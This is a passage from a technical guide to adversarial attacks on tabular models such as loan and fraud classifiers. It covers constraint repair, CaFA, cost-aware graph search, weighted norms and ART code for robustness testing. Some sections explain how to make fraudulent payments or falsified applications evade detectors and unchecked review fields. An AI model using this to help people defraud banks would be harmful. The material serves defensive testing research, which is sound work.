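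A better approach is to let the changes accumulate in an uncorrected copy of the record and correct a second copy for scoring. After six steps of 0.1, the uncorrected values can reach (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), which the correction converts to the new category. This works only if the budget for those columns is above 0.5.

Rounding to the nearest whole number can also exceed the perturbation budget. If the budget lets an applicant's age rise from 40 to at most 42.6, rounding 42.6 to 43 goes over the limit. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) instead rounds towards the original value, which gives 42. However, this removes any change smaller than one unit, even one of 0.9.

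### Recomputing dependent columns

Some columns follow from others by a formula. An applicant doesn't choose the monthly instalment on a loan, because the lender calculates it from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

```
instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / [(1 + r)ᵗ − 1]
```

For a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, (1.01)³⁶ is 1.43077, and the instalment is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.43077 / 0.43077 = 332.14. If an attack lowers the loan to 9,500, the instalment has to become 315.54. Projection replaces the attack's value in the instalment column with the value from the formula. Zeng and colleagues do this after every step of their attack on the Lending Club data.

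The instalment is hard to classify in the editability vector because the applicant can't set it directly but can change it by asking for a smaller loan. If it is marked uneditable and the code restores uneditable columns last, the code returns a loan of 9,500 with the old instalment of 332.14. The code should restore those columns first and then recompute the instalment.

A table may store the interest rate as 12, meaning 12% a year, but the formula needs the monthly rate, r = 0.01. Using r = 0.12 would give an instalment of about 1,221. A tester can catch such mistakes by checking the formula against the original records, with a small tolerance because lenders round to the cent.

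Projection can conflict with the perturbation budget. Extending the loan from 36 to 60 months lowers the instalment from 332.14 to 222.44. If the budget allows the instalment to change by only 25, no value satisfies both the budget and the formula. Zeng and colleagues apply the budget first and the formula second, so the final record satisfies the formula but can exceed the budget. It seems more sensible to apply the budget only to the columns that the attacker sets, since changing the instalment takes no extra effort.

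Recomputing works when a rule sets a column equal to a formula, but an inequality doesn't determine which column to change. Suppose an attack raises a customer's average payment to 220 when the largest payment is 200. Lowering the average or raising the largest payment would satisfy this rule, but either change might break another. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues therefore repair only the equalities, so that repairs can't keep undoing one another.

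### Testing success after the correction

Correcting a perturbed record to make it valid can move it back across the decision boundary. Suppose a bank rejects loan applications with risk scores above 0.192, and an attack changes a loan's duration to 23.6 months, which gives a score of 0.185. The attack counts as successful. But rounding the duration to 24 months might raise the score to 0.201, and the bank would reject the application.

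Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues saw an extreme version of this when they combined PGD with Gurobi, an optimisation solver. On the CTU-13 network traffic data, PGD alone fooled the neural network on every record, but none of the altered records was valid. The solver then found a valid record near each one, but none of these fooled the network. The solver had searched only for records that obeyed the rules, without taking into account how the network would classify them.

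One remedy is to correct every candidate before the model scores it, as the sketch below does for a loan table. `original` is the record under attack in its original units, and `wrapped` is the function from the previous section that adjusts the scores for τ.

```
def correct(z):
    v = unscale(z)
    v[:, whole] = np.round(v[:, whole])
    v = np.clip(v, low, high)
    for g in one_hot_groups:
        v[:, g] = np.eye(len(g))[v[:, g].argmax(axis=1)]
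    v[:, frozen] = original[frozen]
    v[:, INSTALMENT] = instalment(v)
    return rescale(v)

def valid_scores(z):
    return wrapped(correct(z))
```

If the tester passes `valid_scores` to BlackBoxClassifier, every success test inside HopSkipJump uses a corrected record. The attack works on uncorrected numbers, so small steps can add up. The tester therefore has to call `correct` once more on the final result, and should measure the size of the change only after that. The code handles one application at a time because each has its own fixed values.

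Correcting perturbed records makes the model's scores flat between legal values, even for a neural network. ZOO's default step of 0.0001 will almost never change a rounded age, so ZOO needs steps large enough to reach the next legal value. PGD has a similar problem because the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. PGD can avoid this by taking the gradient at the corrected record and applying the step to the uncorrected one.

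Enforcing validity usually takes little extra computation. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* found that it added little to the attacks' total running time.

### Penalties for broken rules

A penalty makes breaking a rule costly without forbidding it. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues translate each rule into a quantity that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves away from it:

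| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + a tiny constant) |
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a is one of the values v₁ … v_k | The smallest of \|a − v₁\| … \|a − v_k\| |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | The sum of their penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | The smaller of their penalties |

Their version of PGD, called C-PGD, then looks for the record that maximises

```
loss(model, x̃) − Σ penaltyⱼ(x̃)
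```

If an altered application has 9 open accounts but only 7 accounts in total, the penalty is 2. Its gradient pushes the number of open accounts down and the total up until the rule holds, then becomes zero. Unlike projection, the penalty handles inequalities without anyone deciding which column should change.

However, the penalty doesn't have to reach zero, and the attack may break a rule if doing so raises the model's loss enough. On a neural network for the Lending Club data, C-PGD produced valid records for 61.68% of the applications and fooled the model on 22.03%, but did both for only 9.85%. On the network traffic data, it produced no valid records. Simonetto and colleagues later suggested that the attack can get stuck in an invalid region because it doesn't check the rules between steps. Their newer attack, CAPGD, therefore also recomputes dependent columns.

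Units can distort the penalties. Lowering the loan to 9,500 without changing the instalment gives a penalty of 16.60, while a proportion that is wrong by 0.2 gives only 0.2. With equal weights, the money rule dominates the search even though the other error may be more serious. Dividing each penalty by a typical value for its rule reduces the problem.

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) measures violations on the same kind of loan data by summing their squares. Squaring puts more weight on large violations but very little on small ones, since an error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the total.

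Penalties work poorly for categorical features. A one-hot column has two legal values, 0 and 1, so its penalty rises from 0 at either value to 0.5 at the midpoint. When an attack starts to switch a category, the penalty therefore pulls it back towards the old category until it is halfway to the new one.

### Searching only among legal values

An attack can avoid illegal values altogether by never proposing them. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, used this approach at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. Their greedy search works as follows:

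1. For each editable column, list the legal alternatives. These are all the existing categories, or a grid of values for a numeric column.
2. Score the record with each alternative in turn.
3. Make the single change that lowers the fraud score most, and start again.

This search needs no gradient and can cross a tree's split thresholds in one move, so it suits tree ensembles. The number of queries is manageable for small tables. In German Credit, the 13 categorical columns have 54 codes in total, which leaves 41 alternatives to a record's current codes. Trying ten values for each of the 7 numeric columns adds 70, so one round takes 111 queries, or fewer if some columns are fixed.

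A list of legal values for each column doesn't guarantee a legal combination. The greedy search still has to recompute dependent columns and reject candidates that break other relationships. It can also miss changes that work only in pairs. Suppose the largest payment has to increase before the average payment can rise above 200. If increasing the largest payment alone raises the fraud score, the search rejects that step and never tries the higher average. Melo and colleagues handle some of these cases by changing related columns together, such as latitude and longitude or all the details of a card. MOEVA, a genetic algorithm, can also change several columns at once.

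### CaFA and rules inferred from data

Writing down hundreds of relationships by hand is slow, and the person testing a model may not know them all. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) infers them from the training data instead. It attacks neural networks in three stages.

First, the system looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that should never occur together. In a table of bank customers, for example, a customer the bank had never contacted before should not have a recorded outcome from an earlier campaign. Because real tables contain errors, the system allows each constraint a violation rate of up to 1%.

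The TabPGD attack searches for a record that fools the model and satisfies the type, range and one-hot rules. It scales each numeric step to the column's range and rounds values in whole-number columns. For a categorical feature, it adds up each one-hot column's gradients over all the steps so far and picks the code with the largest total. If the totals for four checking-account codes are (−0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3), the record gets the second code. This lets a category switch without passing through fractional values. But the chosen code may not be the best, because gradients describe the effect of small changes and switching categories is a large change.

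Finally, if the record breaks any inferred rules, the Z3 solver changes some of its columns until it complies. CaFA lets the solver change as few columns as possible, up to half of them, starting with those that the rules restrict least. An optional step before the solver runs reduces the number of columns that the attack changes.

These are the results for ordinary neural networks, without the optional step:

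| Data set | Records | Fooled the model | Obeyed the inferred rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Before the solver | 99.8% | 19.4% | 19.3% |
| | After the solver | 78.5% | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| Bank | Before the solver | 77.1% | 10.2% | 9.9% |
| | After the solver | 54.5% | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| Adult (census incomes) | Before the solver | 86.6% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| | After the solver | 72.6% | 54.0% | 32.5% |

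The solver lowered the attack's apparent success rate by 14 to 23 percentage points, but the share of records that met both conditions roughly doubled on the census data and rose even more on the other two data sets. Changing fewer columns also helped. Before the solver ran, the optional step raised the share of phishing records that met both conditions from 19.3% to 47.4%, presumably because unchanged columns keep their relationships intact.

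How much these figures mean depends on how accurate the inferred rules are. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured completeness, the share of genuine records that obey all the rules, and soundness, the share of deliberately broken records that the rules reject. Their chosen set of 5,000 rules for the bank data had a completeness of 88.3% and a soundness of 75.1%. A set of 100 rules accepted nearly every genuine record but rejected only 7.1% of the broken ones, while a set of 3.5 million rejected all the broken records but also 85.6% of the genuine ones.

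Even the soundness figure should be read with caution, because it relies on four hand-checked rules. One requires students to be single and at most 35 years old, and another requires administrative staff to have secondary education. These rules describe the customers in this table, but a married student of 40 can open a bank account. An attack that obeys such rules will miss records that a real person could submit, so the model will look more robust than it is. Missing rules make it look less robust than it is. As the rule set for the bank data improved, the share of records meeting both conditions fell from about 78% to about 30%, although the model stayed the same.

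CaFA also can't infer every kind of rule. To save time, the researchers compared each column only with the same column in other records, so their rules can't state the instalment formula or directly require that open accounts not exceed total accounts. Rules like these are better written by hand, but a tester can still use inferred rules to find relationships nobody had thought of.

A small test on real phishing pages showed the same weakness. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 pages, ran the attack on the pages' columns, and tried to edit the pages to match the altered values. For one page, the new values required a web address with one more character and one fewer digit, and a function that sends form data by email. The researchers put the function in code that never runs, and the page evaded the detector while looking exactly the same. They succeeded with up to about 55% of the pages. The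 inferred rules worked no better than simply changing fewer columns, because they missed subtle dependencies between the proportions of different kinds of links.

Researchers have since used CaFA on other models that provide gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses it for tests on the same three data sets because it keeps inputs valid. Tree ensembles would need a different search from TabPGD.

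### Raw and engineered columns

A fraudster can change a payment but can't directly change the card's average payment over the past 30 days. The payment is a raw column, and the average is an engineered column that the bank computes from many transactions. An attack that works directly on the model's inputs treats both as editable, unless the tester holds the average constant. But holding it constant is also wrong, because changing the payment changes the average. *FENCE* (2019) was an early framework for attacks on models with such engineered inputs.

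Melo and colleagues attack the raw columns and then update the engineered ones. If a card's payments in the last hour add up to 1,200, including the current payment of 100, lowering that payment to 50 changes the sum to 1,150. Ratios and other columns that depend on the sum then change too. Changing an engineered column first and then finding raw data to match it is much harder. To raise a card's 24-hour transaction count from 5 to 12, an attacker would have to make or move seven other transactions, which would alter many other columns.

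Changing a payment's time is more complicated because it changes which transactions fall within each time window. Recomputing every window would be slow, so the researchers estimate the new values. For large groups, such as all of a shop's transactions in a month, they look up the average value at the new time. For small groups, such as one card's recent payments, they train a regression model to predict the change. They drop the engineered columns that these models estimate poorly, after checking that the fraud model does about as well without them.

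Their data contained about 180 million transactions from a payment network, with roughly 250 engineered columns. They kept the 34 million payments made without a physical card, of which 1.2% were fraudulent, and used 10 weeks for training, 4 for validation and 6 for testing. They trained a boosted-tree model with LightGBM. Before any attack, it caught 58% of frauds at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The researchers asked fraud experts how hard each change would be for a criminal and gave it a cost:

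| Change to the payment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | Up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | Up to 26 |
| New card number with the other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

Even random search, with 500 tries for each payment, succeeded on 20% to 80% of frauds, depending on the total cost allowed. The success rate jumped once the cost limit was high enough to cover a new card. Greedy search did better at nearly every limit.

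Melo and colleagues then retrained the model on attacked payments. They measured performance as the area under the detection curve for false-alarm rates up to 1%. Moderate attacks lowered the original model's performance by about 30%, and very aggressive ones reduced its performance to that of random guessing. Retraining prevented most of this damage but lowered performance on unattacked payments by between 4% and 7%.

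The results for attacks that change the card may overstate the attacker's success. These attacks reset the card's history, so its transaction count, for example, goes back to 1. A stolen card that its owner still uses would have its own history, and the fraudster's payment might look unusual beside it. The attacks that change the time depend on estimated values, so a few might fail on the real system.

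When an engineered column depends on a single record, a tester can use the toolkits without any estimation. The attack receives only the raw columns, and the function passed to BlackBoxClassifier computes the engineered ones before calling the model. The attack can't set the instalment to the wrong value because the instalment isn't in its array. Sums and counts over time also depend on other transactions, which the function has to look up for each card.

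## Measuring how far a record has been changed

A bank might accept two valid altered loan applications, one with a single unremarkable change and the other with a false salary. An attack's similarity measure determines which of the two it finds. Toolkits mostly offer the L2 and L-infinity norms, which suit images much better than tables.

### What L2 and L-infinity miss

Pixels share one scale, so limiting the size of a change to an image also roughly limits how visible the change is. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two norms are meaningful for a table only if every column is numeric and on the same scale.

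Rescaling columns to a common range does not make equal changes in them equivalent. If ages run from 20 to 70 and loan amounts from 0 to 20,000, min-max scaling turns a difference of ten years and a difference of 4,000 in the loan amount into the same change of 0.2. A reviewer can check the age against an identity document, but an applicant can request a smaller loan without explaining why.

The L2 norm exaggerates changes of category. Switching a one-hot category changes two columns by 1, for an L2 norm of √2 (about 1.41), while moving a min-max-scaled number across its whole range gives only 1. Minimising L2 therefore favours turning the smallest loan into the largest over changing whether the applicant has a telephone.

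The L2 and L-infinity norms also don't measure how many answers the applicant has to falsify. Changing one column by 0.3 and changing nine columns by 0.1 each both give an L2 norm of 0.3. The L-infinity norm is lower for the nine changes, at 0.1 compared with 0.3. As Cartella and colleagues point out, minimising L-infinity leads to small changes in many columns, which are easy to miss in a picture but conspicuous in an application.

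Counting the changed columns, a measure known as L0, avoids this problem. Itzhakev and colleagues consider it relevant to tables because it reflects how practical the changes are. But L0 gives the same result whether the loan amount changes by 1 or by 10,000, so it can't replace a measure of the size of the changes.

### LowProFool: weighting by importance

Ballet and colleagues built LowProFool in 2019 on the idea that experts mostly look at the columns that matter for the decision. The attack multiplies each change pᵢ by an importance vᵢ before taking the norm, and minimises

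```
loss(x + p) + λ · ‖v · p‖
```

where λ sets how much the distance counts against the loss. By default, vᵢ is the absolute Pearson correlation between column i and the correct answer, as *TabAttackBench* describes. If income has an importance of 0.4 and the number of pets 0.02, a change of 0.2 in pets costs as much as a change of 0.01 in income.

Correlation is a crude guide to what an expert checks. It measures only straight-line relationships, so if both very young and very old applicants are risky, age may get a weight near zero. Correlation also has no meaning for unordered categories such as the purpose of a loan, and LowProFool handles only numeric columns.

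LowProFool did poorly in a comparison by He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. They ran five attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) on five data sets, against logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network. One of the attacks was DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps to the nearest decision boundary. These are the results for one healthy person in a diabetes data set, whom the attacks made the logistic regression classify as diabetic:

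| Record | Glucose | Insulin | Body mass index | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 71 | 30.2 | 24 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 136 | 69 | 43.2 | 24.3 |
| DeepFool | 160 | 51 | 49.0 | 32.7 |
| LowProFool | 199 | 31 | 67.1 | 41.7 |

LowProFool changed glucose and body mass index more than the other two attacks did, although it should have changed them very little because they had the most influence on this model. It gave a second person exactly the same glucose and body mass index as the first, which suggests that only the limits of the permitted range stopped it from changing them further. The changes may have been so large because the researchers' λ of 0.5 gave the distance too little weight. Their comparison also used the ordinary L2 norm, which LowProFool doesn't minimise, but that can't explain such large changes to these two columns.

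### A norm for what reviewers check

A column can matter to the model without anyone looking at it. Cartella and colleagues therefore separate the two properties. In their norm, h is 1 for a column that a human checks and 0 otherwise, v is the column's importance to the model, and α and β are numbers from 0 to 1. Each change is multiplied by the weight

```
w = αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]
```

before the attack takes an ordinary norm such as L2. For a checked column, this simplifies to α + βv, and for an unchecked column to β(1 − v). With α = β = 0.5, the weights are:

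| Column | Importance v | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Checked | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Unchecked | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Unchecked | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The measure penalizes changes least in columns that influence the model but that nobody checks. A change of 0.19 in such a column receives the same penalty as a change of 0.01 in an important checked column. LowProFool doesn't distinguish between checked and unchecked columns, and would give both of these a high weight.

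Unimportant unchecked columns get a fairly high weight because changing them achieves little. This matters for BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJump, which start from a different record and so begin with many unnecessary differences from the original. The weight pushes these attacks to undo those differences.

The choice of α and β can defeat the purpose of the norm. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, an unimportant checked column has a weight of 0.28 and an unimportant unchecked column 0.72, so the norm penalizes a change less in the column that a reviewer sees. Setting α at least as high as β prevents this, because checked columns then weigh at least α and unchecked columns at most β. Cartella and colleagues don't report the values they used.

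An unchecked column with v = 1 has a weight of zero, so the attack can move it anywhere in its legal range without increasing the measured change. This happens if a tester scales importances so that the highest is 1 and nobody checks that column. Capping v at 0.95 leaves a weight of 0.025 when β = 0.5, which is small but enough to discourage needless changes.

For German Credit, the researchers assumed that investigators check 10 of the 20 columns, including the purpose and the amount of the loan. With the norm, BoundaryAttack altered 64% fewer checked fields, but this shows only that the attack avoided the columns it was set to avoid. Nobody tested whether investigators look at those ten. A bank could get a better list from its own reviewers or from records of which fields they open.

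### Using a weighted norm without editing the attack

A weighted L2 norm is the same as the ordinary L2 norm on rescaled columns. If every weight wᵢ is positive, a tester can define zᵢ = wᵢxᵢ for the original record and z̃ᵢ = wᵢx̃ᵢ for the altered one. Then

```
‖z̃ − z‖₂ = √Σ(wᵢx̃ᵢ − wᵢxᵢ)²
         = √Σ wᵢ²(x̃ᵢ − xᵢ)²
         = √Σ(wᵢpᵢ)²
```

which is the weighted norm of the change. An unmodified attack can therefore work on z, as long as the model receives z / w. This is also why every weight has to be above zero.

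The same equation shows that ordinary L2 on z-scored data is already weighted. Z-scoring divides each column by its standard deviation, which gives the column a weight of 1/σ.

In ART, the wrapper can go around the `valid_scores` function from the previous section:

```
def weighted_scores(z):
    return valid_scores(z / w)

classifier = BlackBoxClassifier(weighted_scores,
                                input_shape=(61,), nb_classes=2)
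attack = HopSkipJump(classifier, norm=2)
z_adv  = attack.generate(x * w, x_adv_init=start * w)
x_adv  = correct(z_adv / w)
```

A tester who sets `clip_values` also needs to multiply those limits by w. All the columns of a one-hot group should share one weight, and dividing that weight by √2 makes the distance for a complete switch between categories w instead of 1.41w.

Rescaling also changes the directions in which an attack searches. The gradient with respect to zᵢ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ divided by wᵢ, and converting the step back to the original units divides by wᵢ again. If two columns have equal gradients and weights of 0.95 and 0.05, an L2 gradient step moves the column with the smaller weight 361 (19²) times as far. Under L-infinity, rescaling is equivalent to giving each column its own budget of ε/wᵢ.

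A tester who changes only the final distance check in HopSkipJump misses this effect. The L2 version of the attack also uses distance to set the size of its steps and random changes, and it draws the random changes equally in all directions. The search therefore still looks for the nearest record under ordinary L2, and the new norm is used only to measure the result.

Changing the distance measure in the binary search as well wouldn't help. The search moves along a straight line between the accepted record and the original. Halving the distance along that line halves it under any of these norms, so the closest accepted point on the line is the same under all of them.

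Suppose a model accepts an application once the changes in two columns add up to 1, and the columns have weights of 0.95 and 0.05. Minimizing the ordinary L2 norm gives changes of 0.5 and 0.5, with a weighted distance of 0.476. Minimizing the weighted norm gives changes of about 0.003 and 0.997, with a weighted distance of 0.050. An attack that applies the weights only at the end would therefore return a record more than nine times as far away as necessary.

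### Mixed distances for numbers and categories

Another approach is to measure numbers and categories separately and add the results. The simplest version takes the Euclidean distance for the numbers and the Hamming distance, which counts the switches, for the categories:

```
d = √(sum of squared numeric changes) + μ · (number of switched categories)
```

Suppose an applicant's loan amount changes by 0.05 and its duration by 0.10, both min-max scaled, and the checking-account status switches. The L2 norm of the numeric changes is 0.112. Adding μ = 0.2 for the switch gives a total of 0.312, so the switch counts for more than the numeric changes, but they still make up over a third of the total. Ordinary L2 on the one-hot columns gives 1.419, nearly all of it from the switch.

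He and colleagues suggest Gower's distance as an alternative to norms on one-hot columns. It averages the differences across columns, each scaled from 0 to 1. For a number, the difference is the change divided by the column's range. For a category, it is 1 if the category changed and 0 otherwise. The changes above give (0.05 + 0.10 + 1) / 20 = 0.0575 for the 20 columns of German Credit. Without weights, changing a category still counts as much as moving a number across its whole range, so many testers will want column weights here too.

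Toolkits can also use Gower's distance if the columns are rescaled, but with the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Switching a record from one category to another changes two one-hot columns by 1 each, so multiplying the one-hot columns by ½ makes the switch add 1 to the total. If the numeric columns are min-max scaled, the L1 norm of the rescaled change is the Gower distance times the number of original columns. PGD in ART accepts `norm=1`, but HopSkipJump supports only L2 and L-infinity, so a decision-based attack would need new code for Gower's distance.

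Both measures treat every change of category as equal. Changing a loan's purpose from a radio to furniture counts the same as changing it from a radio to a business. Numbering the categories and measuring the gap between the numbers is worse, because a change from code 1 to code 4 would count three times as much as a change from code 1 to code 2, even though the numbering is arbitrary.

### Whether the result looks plausible

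A reviewer of an altered application usually doesn't have the original. If an applicant doubles their stated salary, the reviewer will notice this large change only if the new salary doesn't fit the applicant's job, age or bank statements. Distance from the original matters more when the bank has something to compare the record with, such as last year's application or a customer's usual payments.

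He and colleagues list seven properties of an imperceptible attack. Three of them need knowledge of the subject: whether fixed columns stay fixed, whether values are possible, and whether related columns still agree. The other four have formulas:

- Proximity is the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm of the change.
- Sparsity is the number of changed columns.
- Sensitivity is the sum of the numeric changes after dividing each by its column's standard deviation. It is the L1 norm of the z-scored numbers.
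- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, √(p V⁻¹ pᵀ), where V is the covariance matrix of the data.

The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations between columns into account. Suppose income and loan amount are z-scored and have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.47. The L2 norm is 1.41 in both cases. However, He and colleagues apply the formula to the change in a record, so it doesn't measure whether the new record is unusual. Moving an unusual record towards the average gives the same distance as making the reverse change to an average record. The columns of a one-hot group always add up to 1, so the covariance matrix V can't be inverted. The tester can drop one column from each group or use a pseudo-inverse instead.

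In the experiments, all five attacks changed nearly every numeric column, about 7.5 of 8 in the diabetes data and 30 of 30 in a breast cancer data set. On tables with both numeric and categorical columns, the attacks mostly left the categories unchanged. FGSM and PGD never changed race or sex, but only because a budget of 0.3 is too small to switch a one-hot category. DeepFool has no such limit, and when it attacked a neural network trained on census data, it changed race in 10% of records and marital status in 17%. On data about criminal defendants, it changed one person's age from 80 to 18 but left the age group at "Greater than 45".

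The Carlini-Wagner attack generally made the smallest changes to records for logistic regression and the neural network, but it succeeded on fewer than 30% of records against the linear support vector machine. He et al. conclude that attacks trade off success against imperceptibility, partly because successful examples from the attacks without a fixed budget were further from the original records than unsuccessful ones.

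That comparison may be misleading, because the success rates are close to the models' accuracy. FGSM succeeded on 84.95% of the census records against a logistic regression with an accuracy of 85.26%, and the other data sets show a similar match. The attacks probably flipped almost every prediction, including wrong ones, which then became right and counted as failures. Records that a model gets wrong often lie close to its decision boundary and need only a small change to flip, so the failures could have smaller changes even without any trade-off. Attacking only records that the model classified correctly would settle the question.

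### Coherence and consistency

Itzhakev and colleagues use anomaly detectors to judge whether altered records fit in with real ones. They train a separate detector on the genuine records of each class, then test each altered record with the detector for the class the model now assigns to it. For example, a risky application to a bank may still look like other risky applications after a few small changes, but it may stand out among the safe applications, where the model now places it.

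The experiments used two kinds of detector. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags records that take few splits to separate from the rest. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and reconstructs it, and a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual record. Both wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of genuine records.

The researchers attacked four kinds of tree ensemble on three data sets: Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video broadcasts. They compared BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJump, with corrections for types and uneditable columns, against five transfer attacks. For some columns in the intensive-care data, they trained regression models to predict values consistent with the rest of the altered record, since an attacker wouldn't know the clinical formulas behind those columns.

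The isolation forest flagged every BoundaryAttack record on the Twitter data and 95% to 97% on the intensive-care data, but only 20% to 30% of HopSkipJump's intensive-care records. On the video data, it flagged at most about a quarter of BoundaryAttack's records and almost none from the transfer attacks. Results also depended on the detector, as the autoencoder flagged only half of BoundaryAttack's Twitter records, all from one of the two classes.

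A small L2 distance didn't guarantee that a record would escape detection. On the Twitter data, HopSkipJump had a lower median L2 distance than most of the transfer attacks on most models. But the query-based attacks, including HopSkipJump, changed about 103 columns, compared with about 7 for the transfer attacks. The detectors flagged around half of HopSkipJump's records on two of the four models, while two of the transfer attacks went almost entirely undetected.

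Itzhakev and colleagues also check whether the model reached its decision in a normal way. For each class and column, they record the lowest and highest SHAP values (the column's contributions to the model's output) among genuine training records. An altered record fails if any of its SHAP values falls outside that column's range for the record's new class.

The failure rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the attack, the model and the data, which makes them hard to compare. The range between the lowest and highest values tends to widen with more training records, so the check becomes more lenient. A table with more columns also gives each record more chances to fail. These effects may partly explain the many high rates on the Twitter data (3,320 training records, 115 columns) and the mostly low rates on the intensive-care data (62,848 training records, 74 columns). Running the same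 check on genuine records that the model hasn't seen would give a useful baseline.

An anomaly score is difficult to turn into a norm for a toolkit. A tester can more easily score the finished records, or add the score to the function that tests for success, so that the attack counts a record as accepted only if the anomaly detector also passes it.

### The case for cost instead of similarity

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, reject similarity as the main constraint. Their example is a fraudulent payment of $200 from an Android phone. They ask whether anyone could call a switch to an iPhone imperceptible, and why a bank should worry about a change from $200 to $201 but not one from $200 to $2,000. In their view, a fraudster is limited by the cost of making the change.

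They define two objectives. A cost-bounded attacker looks for any feasible record that changes the model's decision and costs no more than a fixed budget B:

```
c(x, x̃) ≤ B
```

A utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain g from a successful attack, and goes ahead only if the profit reaches a chosen margin m:

```
g − c(x, x̃) ≥ m
```

If the attack can't change the gain g, its cost limit is g − m, where m is the minimum profit the attacker wants, so the limit varies from record to record. Suppose a new card costs $20 and the fraudster wants a profit of at least $40. The card is worth buying for a $2,000 payment but not for a $50 one, whereas a fixed budget of $30 would allow it for both.

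Costs can follow rules that no norm on the original columns can express. Raising a value may cost more than lowering it, and equal changes may cost different amounts. Kireev and colleagues give the example of raising a credit score by paying someone with a perfect score of 1 to share their credit. If each deal halves the remaining gap to 1 and costs $10,000, raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

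### The graph search and what it found

Their attack treats every feasible record as a point in a graph, with a link between any two records that differ in one column. The length of a link is the cost of that change. Starting from the original record, the search works as follows:

1. List every record that differs from the current one in a single column and is still within the budget. For numeric columns, use a grid of values.
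2. Query the model for the score of each.
3. Divide the improvement in score by the cost of the change, and move to the record with the highest result.
4. Stop if the model's decision has changed. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Suppose a new device costs $0.10 and lowers the fraud score by 0.05, while a new card costs $20 and lowers it by 0.30. The device lowers the score by 0.5 per dollar and the card by only 0.015, so the search changes the device first. The greedy search by Melo and colleagues would change the card first, because it picks the largest drop in score. Both searches need only scores and work on tree ensembles.

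Kireev and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet, a neural network for tables. They set the costs partly from prices on darknet markets. For card payments, a different device type cost $0.10, a different email domain $0.20 and a different type of card $20. These are the average success rates across the three models:

| Data set | Spending limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
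| Card payments | $10 | 45.3% |
| | $30 | 56.6% |
| | The amount of the payment | 56.2% |
| Twitter bots | $1,000 | 80.2% |
| | $10,000 | 85.4% |
| | The account's number of followers | 21.6% |

The attacker could change only three columns of a payment (card, device and email domain), and a new card costs more than the $10 budget. The 45.3% that succeeded therefore changed the device, the email domain or both, for at most $0.30. Under an L2 norm on one-hot columns, a new device and a new card would have been equally large changes.

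The Twitter results depend heavily on the objective. An attacker with $1,000 could disguise about 80% of the accounts, but for most of these the disguise would cost more than the account was worth. That conclusion depends on the researchers' rough assumption that each follower gained is worth $1.

The greedy search's median cost equalled the lowest possible cost, although its average was 1.8 times as high and a few records cost over 100 times more than necessary. Against TabNet, it also succeeded more often and at lower cost than a version of PGD with weighted columns. The researchers made this version themselves because no existing attack used the same costs.

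The average profit on home-loan applications, between $400,000 and $600,000, looks too high because the researchers counted the whole loan as gain, which is correct only if the borrower never repays anything. They also used a decision threshold of 0.5 and avoided columns that depend on one another. A fraud system with a much lower threshold would probably be harder to fool for $0.30.

The objective also affects defences. Training on cost-bounded attacks gave the home-loan models little protection against profit-seeking attackers, and made one model more profitable to attack than before. Training on utility-bounded attacks helped against both kinds of attacker. Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training when the attacker's aims are unknown, but the defender still has to estimate the costs and gains. They suggest using a low estimate of the costs, because a model that withstands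 an attacker with low costs should also withstand one with higher costs.

### When visibility matters and when cost does

The methods have much in common, despite the argument over them. If each column has a fixed price per unit of change, the total cost is a weighted L1 norm, which a tester can use through the same rescaling as Gower's distance. Kireev and colleagues describe LowProFool and the norm for checked columns as special cases of their cost model. The main disagreement is over whether the weights should represent a reviewer's attention or an attacker's expenses.

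When a bank approves a payment automatically, nobody looks at the record, so a conspicuous change is no more likely to be caught than a subtle one. The record has to be feasible, and beyond that only the attacker's expenses matter.

The visibility of a change still matters when people review the records. Simonetto and colleagues make this point about critical systems whose operators can stop an attack by checking records manually, citing earlier research with a major bank. They note that none of the earlier tabular approaches they surveyed had compared its measure with human judgements, and they used L2 themselves because it was the most established choice. It is therefore only a guess that a reviewer would miss a change with a low weighted distance.

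Kireev and colleagues leave room for review by letting the risk of detection reduce the expected gain. If a reviewer stops the attack with probability d, and the attacker loses only the gain and the money already spent, the expected profit is

```
(1 − d) · g − c
```

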